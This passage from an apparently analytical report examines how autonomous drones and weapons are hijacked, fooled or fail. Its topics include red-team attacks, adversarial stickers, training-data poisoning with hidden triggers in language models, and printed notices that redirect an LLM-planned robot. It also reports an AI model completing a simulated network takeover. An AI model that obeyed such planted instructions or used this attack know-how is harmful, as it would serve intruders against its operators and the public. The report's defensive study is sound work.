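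The researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter 32 feet long that can fly itself. DARPA also hired professional hackers as a "red team", which quickly broke into the original versions of both. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team got into the helicopter within an hour through faults involving third-party components. It could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In a demonstration on an ordinary quadcopter, hackers got in through the video camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the drone back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

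A camera should have no control over where a drone flies. The hackers could use the camera to gain that control because the drone's programs all ran together, so a flaw in one exposed the rest. The HACMS researchers separated the programs with seL4, a very small *kernel*. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of memory and which devices each program can use. Under seL4, a program can use a resource only if it holds a *capability*, a token that names the resource and specifies what the program may do with it. The kernel stores the tokens itself, so programs cannot forge them.

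Because seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, researchers could prove that it does only what its specification describes. They also proved that no program can gain authority, alter data, or read another program's data unless the designers' policy allows it. For one type of processor, the proofs extend to the binary code that the machine runs.

The quadcopter shows how the designers used this. It has a mission computer, which talks to the ground and runs the camera, and a flight computer, which controls the motors. An order takes the following route:

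1. The radio software receives an encrypted message and passes it on. It does not have the key.
2. A cryptography program, the only one that holds the keys, checks that the message comes from an authorised ground station.
3. If the message passes, the cryptography program forwards it to the flight computer. No other program has a connection that leads there.
4. The flight computer carries out the order.

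The camera software runs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside the real one, and can only send messages to the cryptography program. The designers assumed that an enemy would break into the camera and arranged the rest of the system so that a break-in would not affect the flight.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, whose mission software had 87,000 lines of code. They first put all of it into one virtual machine on top of seL4, then divided it among several virtual machines that could not interfere with one another. Finally, they rewrote the critical parts in a programming language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows. They did not fix the flaws in the camera software, which they left unchanged.

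The red team then tried again with the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. DARPA's *HACMS* says that the team had six weeks and failed. DARPA next gave the hackers full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate an attack that had already partly succeeded, and they could not break out of it. Finally, the researchers repeated the attack in flight with two test pilots aboard, using two pieces of malicious software, neither of which affected the flight. One arrived on a USB stick of the kind that maintenance crews plug in, and the other was in the camera software and tried to change the helicopter's route.

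Six weeks is short compared with the years a hostile state could spend attacking a weapon in service, but few enemies would start with the source code and a foothold inside the aircraft. The published accounts come from DARPA, which paid for the work, and the teams that did it. DARPA is the more enthusiastic, and writes that nobody has hacked the system to this day. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team calls the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and describes them as research prototypes.

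These results break the link between complexity and takeover in Klincewicz's fifth step. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone runs a million lines of code with one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines. If all the programs run together, any of the 100 flaws may give an intruder control of the whole drone. If only 10,000 lines separate the controls from the outside world, the intruder has about one flaw to find, and those lines are few enough to verify. The total amount of code therefore matters less than the amount that protects the controls.

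Part of his argument still holds, however, because the helicopter's camera was harmless. An intruder who controlled it could at most send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received. In an autonomous weapon, the software that processes the camera's images helps decide what to shoot, so an intruder who controlled it could influence the choice of targets without breaking into any other part of the system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method offers less benefit when security depends on the behaviour of large trusted components. Designers could put a small verified program between the targeting software and the trigger to block, for instance, shots outside a set area, but a compromised weapon could still fire on the wrong people within that area.

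### What a proof leaves out

A proof about software shows that a program meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. An attacker who cannot make the program break its specification can still look for a gap in the specification or make an assumption false.

The HACMS designers specified that the aircraft should carry out any order from an authorised user, including an order to crash. They had good reason, since an army may need to destroy its own drone, and engineers cannot list in advance every order a commander might legitimately give. So a drone with perfect software would still fly into its own base if the order were authentic and correctly formatted. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes the same point about the verified autopilot from HACMS, whose guarantee on incoming commands protected only against malformed messages. A specification can also omit something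 by mistake, and the software can still be proved to meet it.

Authentication makes security depend on the keys and the people who hold them. The proofs assume that no enemy has the keys. If an attacker can pass as an authorised user, Cofer and colleagues write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". An officer who changes sides already has authorised access.

The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the researchers' mathematical model describes. According to *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019), the seL4 proofs did not yet cover the kernel's start-up, treated the memory hardware only in simplified form, and did not rule out *timing channels*. In a timing channel, a program works out parts of a secret key it isn't allowed to read by measuring how long other operations take. Heiser described these gaps as work in progress, and researchers may have closed some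 of them since.

The helicopter also contained parts that nobody had verified. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system because the hardware required it. The designers accepted this because the seL4-protected mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either. HACMS showed that seL4 can contain malicious camera software from a supplier, but it cannot contain a malicious processor, because the kernel runs on the processor. The proofs would therefore not protect against an enemy who got a doctored chip into the factory.

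Sensors and radio links also remain exposed. The University of Texas team brought down its helicopter drone with false GPS signals without altering its software, so a verified autopilot would have descended in the same way. The HACMS proofs did not cover jamming because no software can stop an enemy from transmitting. The designers could only require the aircraft to switch to a preset behaviour when the link failed.

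Even so, verification helps most against the flaws that are most dangerous to a fleet. A flaw in the software that handles radio messages may give an enemy control of every drone within range, from a safe distance, while a bribed officer or a doctored batch of chips gives control of only some drones, at some risk of discovery. But verification doesn't rule out flaws in seL4's unproved parts, which every weapon built on it would share.

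### Software that learns from examples

The most important component of an autonomous weapon is its target recognition system, which is usually a neural network. The network turns the pixels of a picture into a label through many multiplications and additions. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them over many rounds of training until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Klincewicz mentions neural networks but explicitly leaves machine learning out of his argument, so his case about bugs in complex programs does not directly cover these networks.

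Engineers can verify the code that does a neural network's arithmetic, but not that the network labels pictures correctly. For that they would need a mathematical specification of which pictures show a tank, and nobody can write one, which is why engineers train a network instead of writing rules. Researchers can prove narrower things, for example that the label for one particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Such a proof does not cover mud, smoke or a tarpaulin over the turret.

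A network that works at the start of a war may also get worse, for instance because soldiers change their uniforms (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The paper is a short piece of advocacy with no tests of its own, but this claim is hard to dispute.

An enemy can attack a network while it is in use by showing it something that it will mislabel. The attacker calculates a pattern that shifts the network's output towards the wrong answer and puts it on a real object. Isolation of the HACMS kind does not help, because the image reaches the proper program through the proper camera. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A road-sign recognition network classified it as a different sign, chosen in advance, in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

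Later work suggests that such figures do not carry over well to finished products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercially sold cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research implied, probably in part because many of these cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must then fool the camera continuously, because a single correct reading defeats the attack. Weapon designers could use the same method, although they would have to apply it to targets that move, such as tanks.

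An enemy can also interfere earlier, by slipping misleading examples into the training data, which is called *poisoning*. The most worrying version plants a hidden trigger, so that the network behaves normally until it sees a certain mark and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the testers do not know which mark to use. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and language models are not target recognisers, but the result is evidence against the idea that a very large training set protects a network from poisoning.

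Under this report's definitions, misleading a drone's camera is deception, not takeover. A hidden trigger is harder to classify. If a drone attacks whatever carries a particular mark, anyone who knows the mark can direct the drone without sending it an order, and no cryptographic check will detect this.

### What DARPA is trying to find out

There are few public figures on how well any of this works against military systems. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for its programme on attacks against battlefield AI, states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". Most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the AI, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An enemy in the field has neither advantage unless they have captured a drone.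 They can then copy its network and test thousands of patterns on it in private, which is a strong reason to put anti-tamper measures on cheap drones too.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme meant to produce a red team for AI, as HACMS had one for software. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan is four months of preparation, then nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles and nine against drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the AI model, when an enemy could also target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

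The test vehicles make the attackers' job harder than it was in the stop-sign experiment. The ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors. A sticker that fools a colour camera may not show up on a thermal one. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about the system, which should show how much an enemy would gain by capturing a vehicle.

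The contracts known so far are small. BAE Systems received 3.9 million dollars (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), and Kitware, a software company, has about 4 million dollars to develop attacks that work in the physical world. No results appear to be public yet, so claims that learned components are hopelessly easy to fool in battle, or that they are safe enough, still rest largely on experiments with road signs and photographs.

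### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Until recently, finding an unknown flaw in a well-made program took scarce specialists weeks or months. AI systems now do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a real one would be harder to attack.

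Defenders use the same tools. Mozilla said that month that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of the same model. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and fixed 43 of them without human help. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

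All of these results come from ordinary networks and software, not weapons. Company networks consist of well-known commercial products, whereas much military software is secret and runs on specialised hardware away from the internet. The difference is smaller for cheap drones, many of which use commercial parts and open-source autopilots. The HACMS quadcopter, for example, began as a hobby drone. An enemy who recovers readable software from a wreck can also use an AI system to search it for flaws.

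Whether the manufacturer or the enemy gains more depends partly on timing. A manufacturer can search its own source code before any drone leaves the factory, while the enemy has to capture a drone first. The manufacturer loses that advantage once the weapons are in service. Cofer and colleagues note that the software built into vehicles is often difficult to patch, partly because authorities have certified a particular version. If AI tools find hundreds of flaws in an old weapon, its owner may know about them for months before every unit is repaired, and an enemy with similar tools may find the same flaws.

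Secrecy could slow the defenders further. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's new software rules encourage developers to use AI to improve security, but forbid them to put non-public code into AI services that the department has not approved. This is prudent, since a leak would give the enemy the code. But American developers may have to wait for approval before using the newest model on a drone's software, while an enemy who has captured the drone can use that model immediately.

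If software is proven to have a property for every input, no attack tool can find an input that violates it, so better tools would push intruders towards the hardware, keys and sensors that the proofs don't cover. AI may also reduce the labour of writing proofs, which has been the main obstacle to their use. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In 2024 a team that included Microsoft researchers described AutoVerus, a system that uses language models to write proofs about Rust programs. It succeeded on more than 90 per cent of 150 small tasks. A drone's control software is far larger than the programs in those tasks. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI, however, because a separate program checks each proof and rejects faulty ones. They would still have to read the specification, since an AI system could correctly prove a property that is too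 weak to protect anything.

Making proofs easier to produce would do little for the target recogniser, because there is no specification to prove it against. AI can still help its designers by generating many misleading pictures, and they can then retrain the network to label these correctly. This retraining usually protects a network well against the patterns it was trained on, but less well against new ones.

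## Do built-in safeguards work once control is lost?

Built-in safeguards usually work, but they fail more often in war than in tests, and often for the same reason that the owner lost control. The best-measured safeguard is a self-destruct device on an Israeli artillery bomblet. Bomblets with this device had a failure rate of about 1 per cent in a Norwegian trial and about 10 per cent at sites in Lebanon. Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for drone safeguards. The evidence on those comes from accidents, which show that a safeguard failed but not how often it worked.

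### Timers

A *self-destruct* timer blows up a weapon after a set period. A *self-deactivation* timer leaves it intact but unable to attack, and the simplest one is a battery that runs flat. Turchin's ten-hour limit for drones would be a self-deactivation timer. The advantage of physical timers is that a hacker cannot lengthen a burning chemical fuse or recharge a battery in flight through the software.

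Most of the data come from cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people years later. Israel Military Industries designed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer of them, and it had a reputation as the best of its type. It works as follows:

1. A spinning artillery shell ejects 49 bomblets in mid-air.
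2. Each bomblet trails a ribbon. The drag on the ribbon unscrews the firing pin, which until then holds a small slide in place.
3. The spin throws the slide outwards. This arms the bomblet and lights a slow-burning chemical delay.
4. When the bomblet hits the ground, the firing pin strikes the detonator.
5. If the bomblet does not explode, the delay should fire the same detonator a few seconds later.

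King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared a large Norwegian trial with three sites in southern Lebanon, which Israel shelled in 2006:

| | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| East of Aytarun, Lebanon | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun, Lebanon | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah, Lebanon | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

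In Lebanon, the researchers worked out how many bomblets had fallen by counting spent shell parts, but they left out shells that had not opened properly. Including those shells would have doubled the failure rate at Bafliyah to 25 per cent.

The three sites received fewer than 400 bomblets, and the researchers learned of a site only if it contained duds, so 10 per cent may be too high as an average for the whole war. But a rate of 1 per cent would have produced about four duds at these sites, and there were 42. Another site had at least 20 duds within a 50-metre square. At 1 per cent, about 40 shells would have had to land on the same spot, and the ground showed no sign of such a heavy strike. King and colleagues were writing during negotiations for a treaty against cluster munitions, and they argued against exempting bomblets with self-destruct devices, but they published their counts for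 each site, so readers can check them.

One reason for the gap is that the trial barely tested the self-destruct device. The Norwegian range is flat, hard gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always works. Only 35 armed bomblets failed to explode on impact, and the self-destruct device worked in 26 of them (74 per cent). Without the device, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11, so the low figure was almost entirely due to the impact fuze.

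About half of the duds in Lebanon had armed fully, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. These made up roughly 5 per cent of all the bomblets at the three sites, compared with 0.1 per cent in Norway. Soft ground is unlikely to be the main reason, since much of the ground at these sites was hard and stony too. King and colleagues suspect faulty explosive parts. A bad detonator would disable both systems because they share it.

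The other half had not armed fully, some because neighbouring bomblets had dented them on the way out of the shell, and others because they had collided or lost their ribbons. Their self-destruct devices never started, because the movement that arms a bomblet also lights the self-destruct delay. The arming mechanism, a safeguard against exploding too early, had stopped another safeguard from working. Unarmed duds are not safe either. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* describes a test in which 19.4 per cent of unarmed M85 duds exploded when put in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling.

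American landmines with electronic self-destruct timers have failed far more often than the Pentagon claimed. It said that only about one in 10,000 would fail to destroy itself, so about 12 of the roughly 118,000 used by American forces in the 1991 Gulf War should have survived. The GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one part of Kuwait had found well over a thousand.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, which accompanied a new issue of the M85 study, rejects the claim that any bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. Data from three sites show that test-range figures are a poor basis for predicting how a safeguard will perform in war, though they can't prove that no bomblet could achieve that rate.

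Drones have one advantage over bomblets, because a drone whose timer fails still comes down when its battery or fuel runs out. The M85 figures are therefore more relevant to weapons that can lie in wait, such as mines or ground robots that use little power when stationary.

### Ten thousand weapons and one battery

Suppose an army releases 10,000 autonomous munitions designed to shut down after ten hours. If the timer fails in 1 per cent of them, 100 stay live, and if it fails in 10 per cent, the rate at the Lebanese sites, 1,000 do.

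A second shutdown device could help a great deal. If it and the timer each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both fail in one munition out of 10,000. But if both run off the same battery, and a dead battery causes half of each device's failures, dead batteries leave 50 of the 10,000 munitions live, however many devices share the battery. If dead batteries cause all the failures, the second device adds no protection and 100 munitions stay live.

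A munition with a dead battery can still explode if, for example, it has a mechanical impact fuze. If the detonator needs that battery, the munition becomes inert when the battery dies. Designers can therefore make some failures harmless by choosing which parts depend on which others.

In real aircraft, too, a single fault can disable several systems. In June 2015 a fuel leak started a fire aboard an American Predator. According to the US Air Force accident report, the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. The crew lost the aircraft, and the emergency routine for a lost link could not fly it home because the routine needed the damaged flight controls.

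Failure rates are also a poor guide to the effects of deliberate attack. If the two shutdown devices share a software flaw, an intruder might disable both in all 10,000 munitions at once, even though tests had shown that accidental failures were independent.

### Area limits

An area limit, or *geofence*, compares the weapon's estimated position with a boundary stored in its memory. When the weapon reaches the boundary, the software turns it round, lands it or prevents it from firing. This works only if the position estimate is accurate. False GPS signals like those at White Sands could lead a drone across its boundary while its software still calculated a position well inside.

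Designers also have to decide what happens when jamming cuts off GPS. If the drone has to stop, an enemy can disable it with a transmitter. If it carries on, it has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows over time. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 50 kilometres in 20 minutes, so an error of 5 per cent in the estimated distance puts it 2.5 kilometres out. Designers can allow for this by drawing the boundary well short of anything the drone must not hit, but this leaves the drone less room to operate. Cameras that match the ground below against stored maps also reduce the error, which makes the drone more resistant to jamming and the boundary more reliable.

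Users of commercial drones have been able to remove built-in limits they didn't want. The Chinese manufacturer DJI built no-fly zones into its drones, and sellers were soon offering software that removed the restrictions. In January 2025, DJI itself replaced the zones in the United States with warnings.

### Lost-link routines

When a drone stops receiving orders, it follows a lost-link routine that the crew loaded in advance. Typically, it circles while trying to reconnect, then flies home along a set path. Brief losses of contact are common and mostly harmless.

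On 13 September 2009 an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on course to leave the country, according to US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes a spokesman as saying that the order to shoot it down came only after every attempt to regain control had failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a *New York Times* report on leaked documents, adds that a missile knocked out the engine and the Reaper's crew then regained control and steered it into a mountainside.

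The Reaper's lost-link routine was the safeguard that should have turned it back. None of these accounts explains whether the routine failed to start, followed a bad route or ran on damaged equipment. Force worked as a last resort because there was only one Reaper, and it was slow and could not defend itself.

On 31 January 2017, a US Army RQ-7 Shadow, a small unarmed reconnaissance drone, lost contact with its ground station almost immediately after launch in Arizona. Its software should have brought it back or made it circle, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). Instead, it flew into New Mexico and then north, and ten days later a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, 623 miles from where it started. The return routine evidently failed, but no cause seems to be public. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, told Stars and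 Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* that systems can fail very quickly when their programming is pushed outside its parameters.

Fortune (2017) gave the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles, which is probably how far its radio link reaches, not how far it can fly on a tank of fuel. Anyone who used that figure to predict where a lost Shadow might come down would have been wrong by a factor of eight.

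Other accidents show how a routine can go wrong even when it starts:

- **Old instructions.** The routine follows the last instructions that got through. In a crash described in Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018), the pilot tried to send updated emergency instructions but also switched off a modem that the link needed. Another Reaper on the ground was interfering with the signal at the same time.
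- **Too little time.** In Kuwait in 2020 a Reaper was rolling along the runway after landing when another crew used its radio frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, it lost its link and veered left off the runway. A routine for flying home cannot help an aircraft that is already on the ground.
- **A bad handover.** In 2023 a Reaper lost its link as it touched down, and its software made it take off again. It stalled four seconds after the link returned. The US Air Force report blamed the lost link and the crew, who had not checked their throttle and pitch settings while the software was flying.

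Sometimes nobody can tell whether the lost-link routine worked. A Predator lost its link in 2017, about 16 hours into a mission, and Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reported that the aircraft's location was still unknown.

When control is lost, boats have a simpler option than aircraft because they can stop. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters. Dawn also reported that, weeks earlier, an accident with another autonomous boat had thrown the captain of a support vessel into the sea. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists software problems, communication failures and human error among the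 causes.

In the July collision, whatever should have kept the second boat clear of obstacles failed. The accident also shows that stopping is not always safe, because a stationary boat is an obstacle for other boats nearby. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in a Navy test earlier that year, more than a dozen drone boats stopped in the water when a fail-safe activated, becoming a hazard to other vessels.

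### Firing locks and nuclear weapons

A firing lock is a barrier between the decision to fire and the weapon. It can be a pin that a soldier pulls before launch, a switch that stays open until a missile has flown a safe distance, or a device that needs a code.

Nuclear weapons have the most developed locks. Their designers must meet the "always/never" requirement that a weapon always work when a legitimate order comes and never go off otherwise. These requirements conflict because every lock that prevents an unauthorised explosion can also jam when a legitimate order comes.

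The *permissive action link* is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that guards against unauthorised use. It blocks the signals that arm the warhead until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and designers bury the switch so deep that a thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass it. President Kennedy ordered these links for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, amid concern that allied soldiers or intruders might seize the weapons.

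A code doesn't protect a weapon if its users choose one that is easy to guess. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the US Air Force once set a launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

A safeguard can also stop a weapon from working when it is needed. In the American W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, a motor had to pull a neutron-absorbing wire out of the core before the warhead could explode. This made accidents less likely, but in the 1960s engineers found that the wire could become brittle and break on the way out. Many of the warheads might have been duds, so the safeguard had damaged the deterrent without anyone noticing.

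Accidents are a different problem from theft, because a fire or a lightning strike doesn't enter a code. A burning aircraft might melt a lock, or send stray current to the detonators. Modern American warheads deal with this in three steps:

1. A barrier surrounds the parts that set off the explosion and keeps stray electricity out.
2. The only way through is a *strong link*, a switch that closes only when it receives a particular long pattern of signals. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern.
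3. Inside the barrier sits a *weak link*, a part that the warhead cannot explode without. Designers make it fail at a lower temperature than the strong link.

In a fire, the weak link fails first and makes the warhead inert, so electricity can't set off the explosion even if the strong link then melts. A standard set in 1968 requires that an accident such as a fire or crash have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Engineers can't test enough warheads to measure such a small chance directly, so they combine tests of single parts with calculations that partly depend on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

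The weak link shows that a deliberate weak point can be a safeguard. An enemy who triggers it gets a dead warhead and no control over it. A feature that can only make a weapon inert is therefore much less dangerous in enemy hands than a channel that accepts orders. Such a feature still carries a risk, because an enemy who found an easy way to trigger it from a distance could disarm a whole force. The weak link avoids this risk because the enemy would have to heat the warhead itself.

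Drone designers could copy the weak link, for example by building the firing circuit so that it needs a part that burns out after a fixed number of hours, whatever the software does. The permissive action link is harder to copy. A nuclear bomb stays locked for nearly all of its life because the order to use it may never come. An autonomous weapon has to be able to fire without further authorization, so someone must open its lock before launch, and the lock then gives no protection during the flight. Nuclear weapons are also few, costly and constantly guarded, whereas cheap drones may number in the hundreds of thousands.

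### Software that vetoes an attack

Arkin's "ethical governor" is a lock that opens and closes during the mission, according to what the weapon is about to do. In the design he published in 2009, it works in four steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions, such as attacking a place of worship. A single match blocks the attack.
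3. It then looks for a positive reason to attack, meaning an order that calls for force against such a target. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and aiming point, and permits only those options whose harm is in proportion to the military value of the target.

Arkin's team tried this in simulations. In one, an uncrewed aircraft found a group of enemy fighters in a cemetery and did not fire. The simulation supplied the governor with both facts, that the place was a cemetery and that the people were fighters. The test therefore showed that the rules worked when the facts were correct, but it didn't measure how often a robot would get the facts right.

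The governor's main weakness is that it relies on the target recogniser. If the recogniser labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor checks an attack on a troop carrier and allows it. A separate source of facts, such as a stored map of schools and hospitals, would help, but it wouldn't show where the bus is.

An intruder might also rewrite the governor unless designers isolate it, as HACMS did with the helicopter's flight controls. *Risks and Control Measures*, Maathuis and Cools's review of proposed protections for autonomous weapons, describes a related system, ContainerDrone, which detects breaches of security rules during an attack and switches the drone to a secure mode.

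Even a governor with perfect information may fail to detect that a weapon is following orders from the wrong person. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) studied this problem in civilian robots that get their plans from a language model. In their example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to one nurses' station when its camera picks up a printed notice redirecting all deliveries to another. The robot can go there without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit, so a program that checks only for physical danger will approve the trip.

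AuthGuard-R adds a second check. Before the mission starts, the operator signs a cryptographic record of which robot may do what, with which objects, where and until when. The software compares every action with that record, which the language model cannot change.

The researchers wrote eleven test actions that were physically safe but outside the signed mission, and seven legitimate ones. Safety rules alone allowed all eleven unauthorised actions. With AuthGuard-R added, the system blocked all eleven and still allowed the seven legitimate ones. The researchers designed the eleven actions by hand to satisfy the safety rules, so the test shows that these rules can allow unauthorised actions, but not how often a real attacker could exploit this.

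The researchers also ran 240 trials in which false instructions reached a real language model. The model followed them in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected every resulting action. In an early run, however, AuthGuard-R wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission did not specify that the robot could do so only when its battery was low. The researchers call their results preliminary. They did not test weapons and had not yet connected the system to a full robot simulator.

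A hijacked armed drone could attack a lawful target that its owner never ordered it to attack. Arkin's governor already requires an order, but a signature would help to show who gave it. For high-risk actions, AuthGuard-R can require several people to sign, so that neither a thief with one stolen key nor a disloyal general could act alone. But soldiers under attack may not have time to collect several signatures, so an army would probably collect them before launch, when nobody knows exactly what the weapon will find.

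## Does resistance to the enemy make a weapon harder for its owner to stop?

It depends on how the weapon resists. A drone that checks whether each order is genuine rejects orders from strangers but still accepts its owner's. Leaving out the radio receiver also prevents strangers from sending the drone orders by radio, but then its owner can't use radio to stop it.

### Where hardening and control conflict

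A radio link lets a commander call off an attack, but an enemy can imitate or jam its signals. As long as the keys are safe, authentication defeats imitation without reducing the owner's control. It doesn't help against jamming, which stops the order from arriving.

An army can resist jamming and still keep a stop command. For example, operators of fibre-optic drones in Ukraine can break off an attack through the cable until the last moment. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

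Over longer distances, designers can use *spread-spectrum* radio to help protect a stop command from jamming. The transmitter spreads the signal over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, following a secret pattern stored in the receiver. The receiver uses the pattern to gather the signal back together, while the jammer's noise stays spread out. The gain over the jammer is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate, so it is largest for messages that can be sent slowly, such as a short stop command.

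Suppose a drone is 100 kilometres from its owner's transmitter and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the jamming reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the owner's signal. Spread over a 10-megahertz band, a steering link that carries 100,000 bits a second gains a factor of 100 against the jamming, which is too little to get through. A stop channel that carries only 100 bits a second gains a factor of 100,000, which makes its signal ten times stronger than the jamming. An authenticated order of 600 bits would take six seconds to arrive. A jammer within 100 metres of the drone would still block it.

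A link that is too weak to fly the drone may be good enough to stop it. An extra receiver for the stop command adds cost and weight, and a flaw in its software could let an intruder in. But a receiver that never transmits doesn't reveal the drone's position.

Onboard autonomy lets a drone finish its attack without a link to its operator, but the owner may still need to call the attack off, for example because a ceasefire begins or friendly troops move into the area. An autonomous drone can carry a receiver for stop commands, so adding autonomy doesn't require removing the antenna. An army may reasonably decide that the receiver isn't worth its price on a cheap drone that will crash within the hour anyway, but that reasoning is weaker for a ground robot that can wait in a field for weeks.

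Sealing a weapon against captors also makes it harder to repair. A circuit that erases the cryptographic keys when the casing opens works the same way whether an enemy or a mechanic opens it. Investigators who open a recovered runaway drone may destroy the records that would have shown what went wrong, unless the designers store an encrypted copy outside the seal.

Landmines raised a similar problem decades ago. Some have *anti-handling devices*, which set off the mine if anyone disturbs it. These devices hinder enemy deminers, but they can also kill the owner's deminers and, after the war, civilians. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has stopped working. Drone designers could likewise make the physical protections end when the weapon shuts down, although an enemy could then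 study the wreck.

### RAND's rules for robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest set of proposals for reconciling security with a stop command. Their report for the American research institute RAND, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, addresses the risk that an enemy or a rogue AI could exploit a flaw common to millions of robots and turn them on the public. It mainly covers civilian machines such as delivery drones, self-driving cars and humanoid household robots, and excludes robots that an enemy state builds for war. The report presents its rules as examples that would need further work.

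Two of the rules seem to contradict each other. One would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources. Another would require every robot to carry a receiver for safe-shutdown signals. They fit together if the shutdown receiver accepts only authenticated orders, and Vermeer and colleagues do allow an encrypted channel for a human controller or an "overwatch authority" that can direct robots which are malfunctioning or hijacked. Such a channel demands a good deal of its authentication:

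- **Capturing a robot must not reveal how to forge orders.** A *digital signature* makes this possible. The owner signs each order with a private key, and the robot checks it with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. An enemy who extracts the public key from a wreck still can't command other robots.
- **Old orders must not work twice.** Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine stop command and replay it during the next battle. Each order therefore needs a number or a time, and the robot must reject any that it has already received.
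- **The check must survive a hijacking.** If the stop command passes through the main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can ignore it. A separate circuit would have to check the signature and cut power to the motors or the firing system itself.

Safe shutdown is hardest in the air, because cutting the power makes a drone fall on whatever is below. Vermeer and colleagues propose an order of priorities for a robot that is shutting down: to avoid people, then to avoid critical infrastructure, and finally to move to a safe area. A drone needs working navigation to follow these priorities, and a hijacked or damaged one may not have it. A simple circuit can be very secure, but it can only switch things off, so it can't steer the drone.

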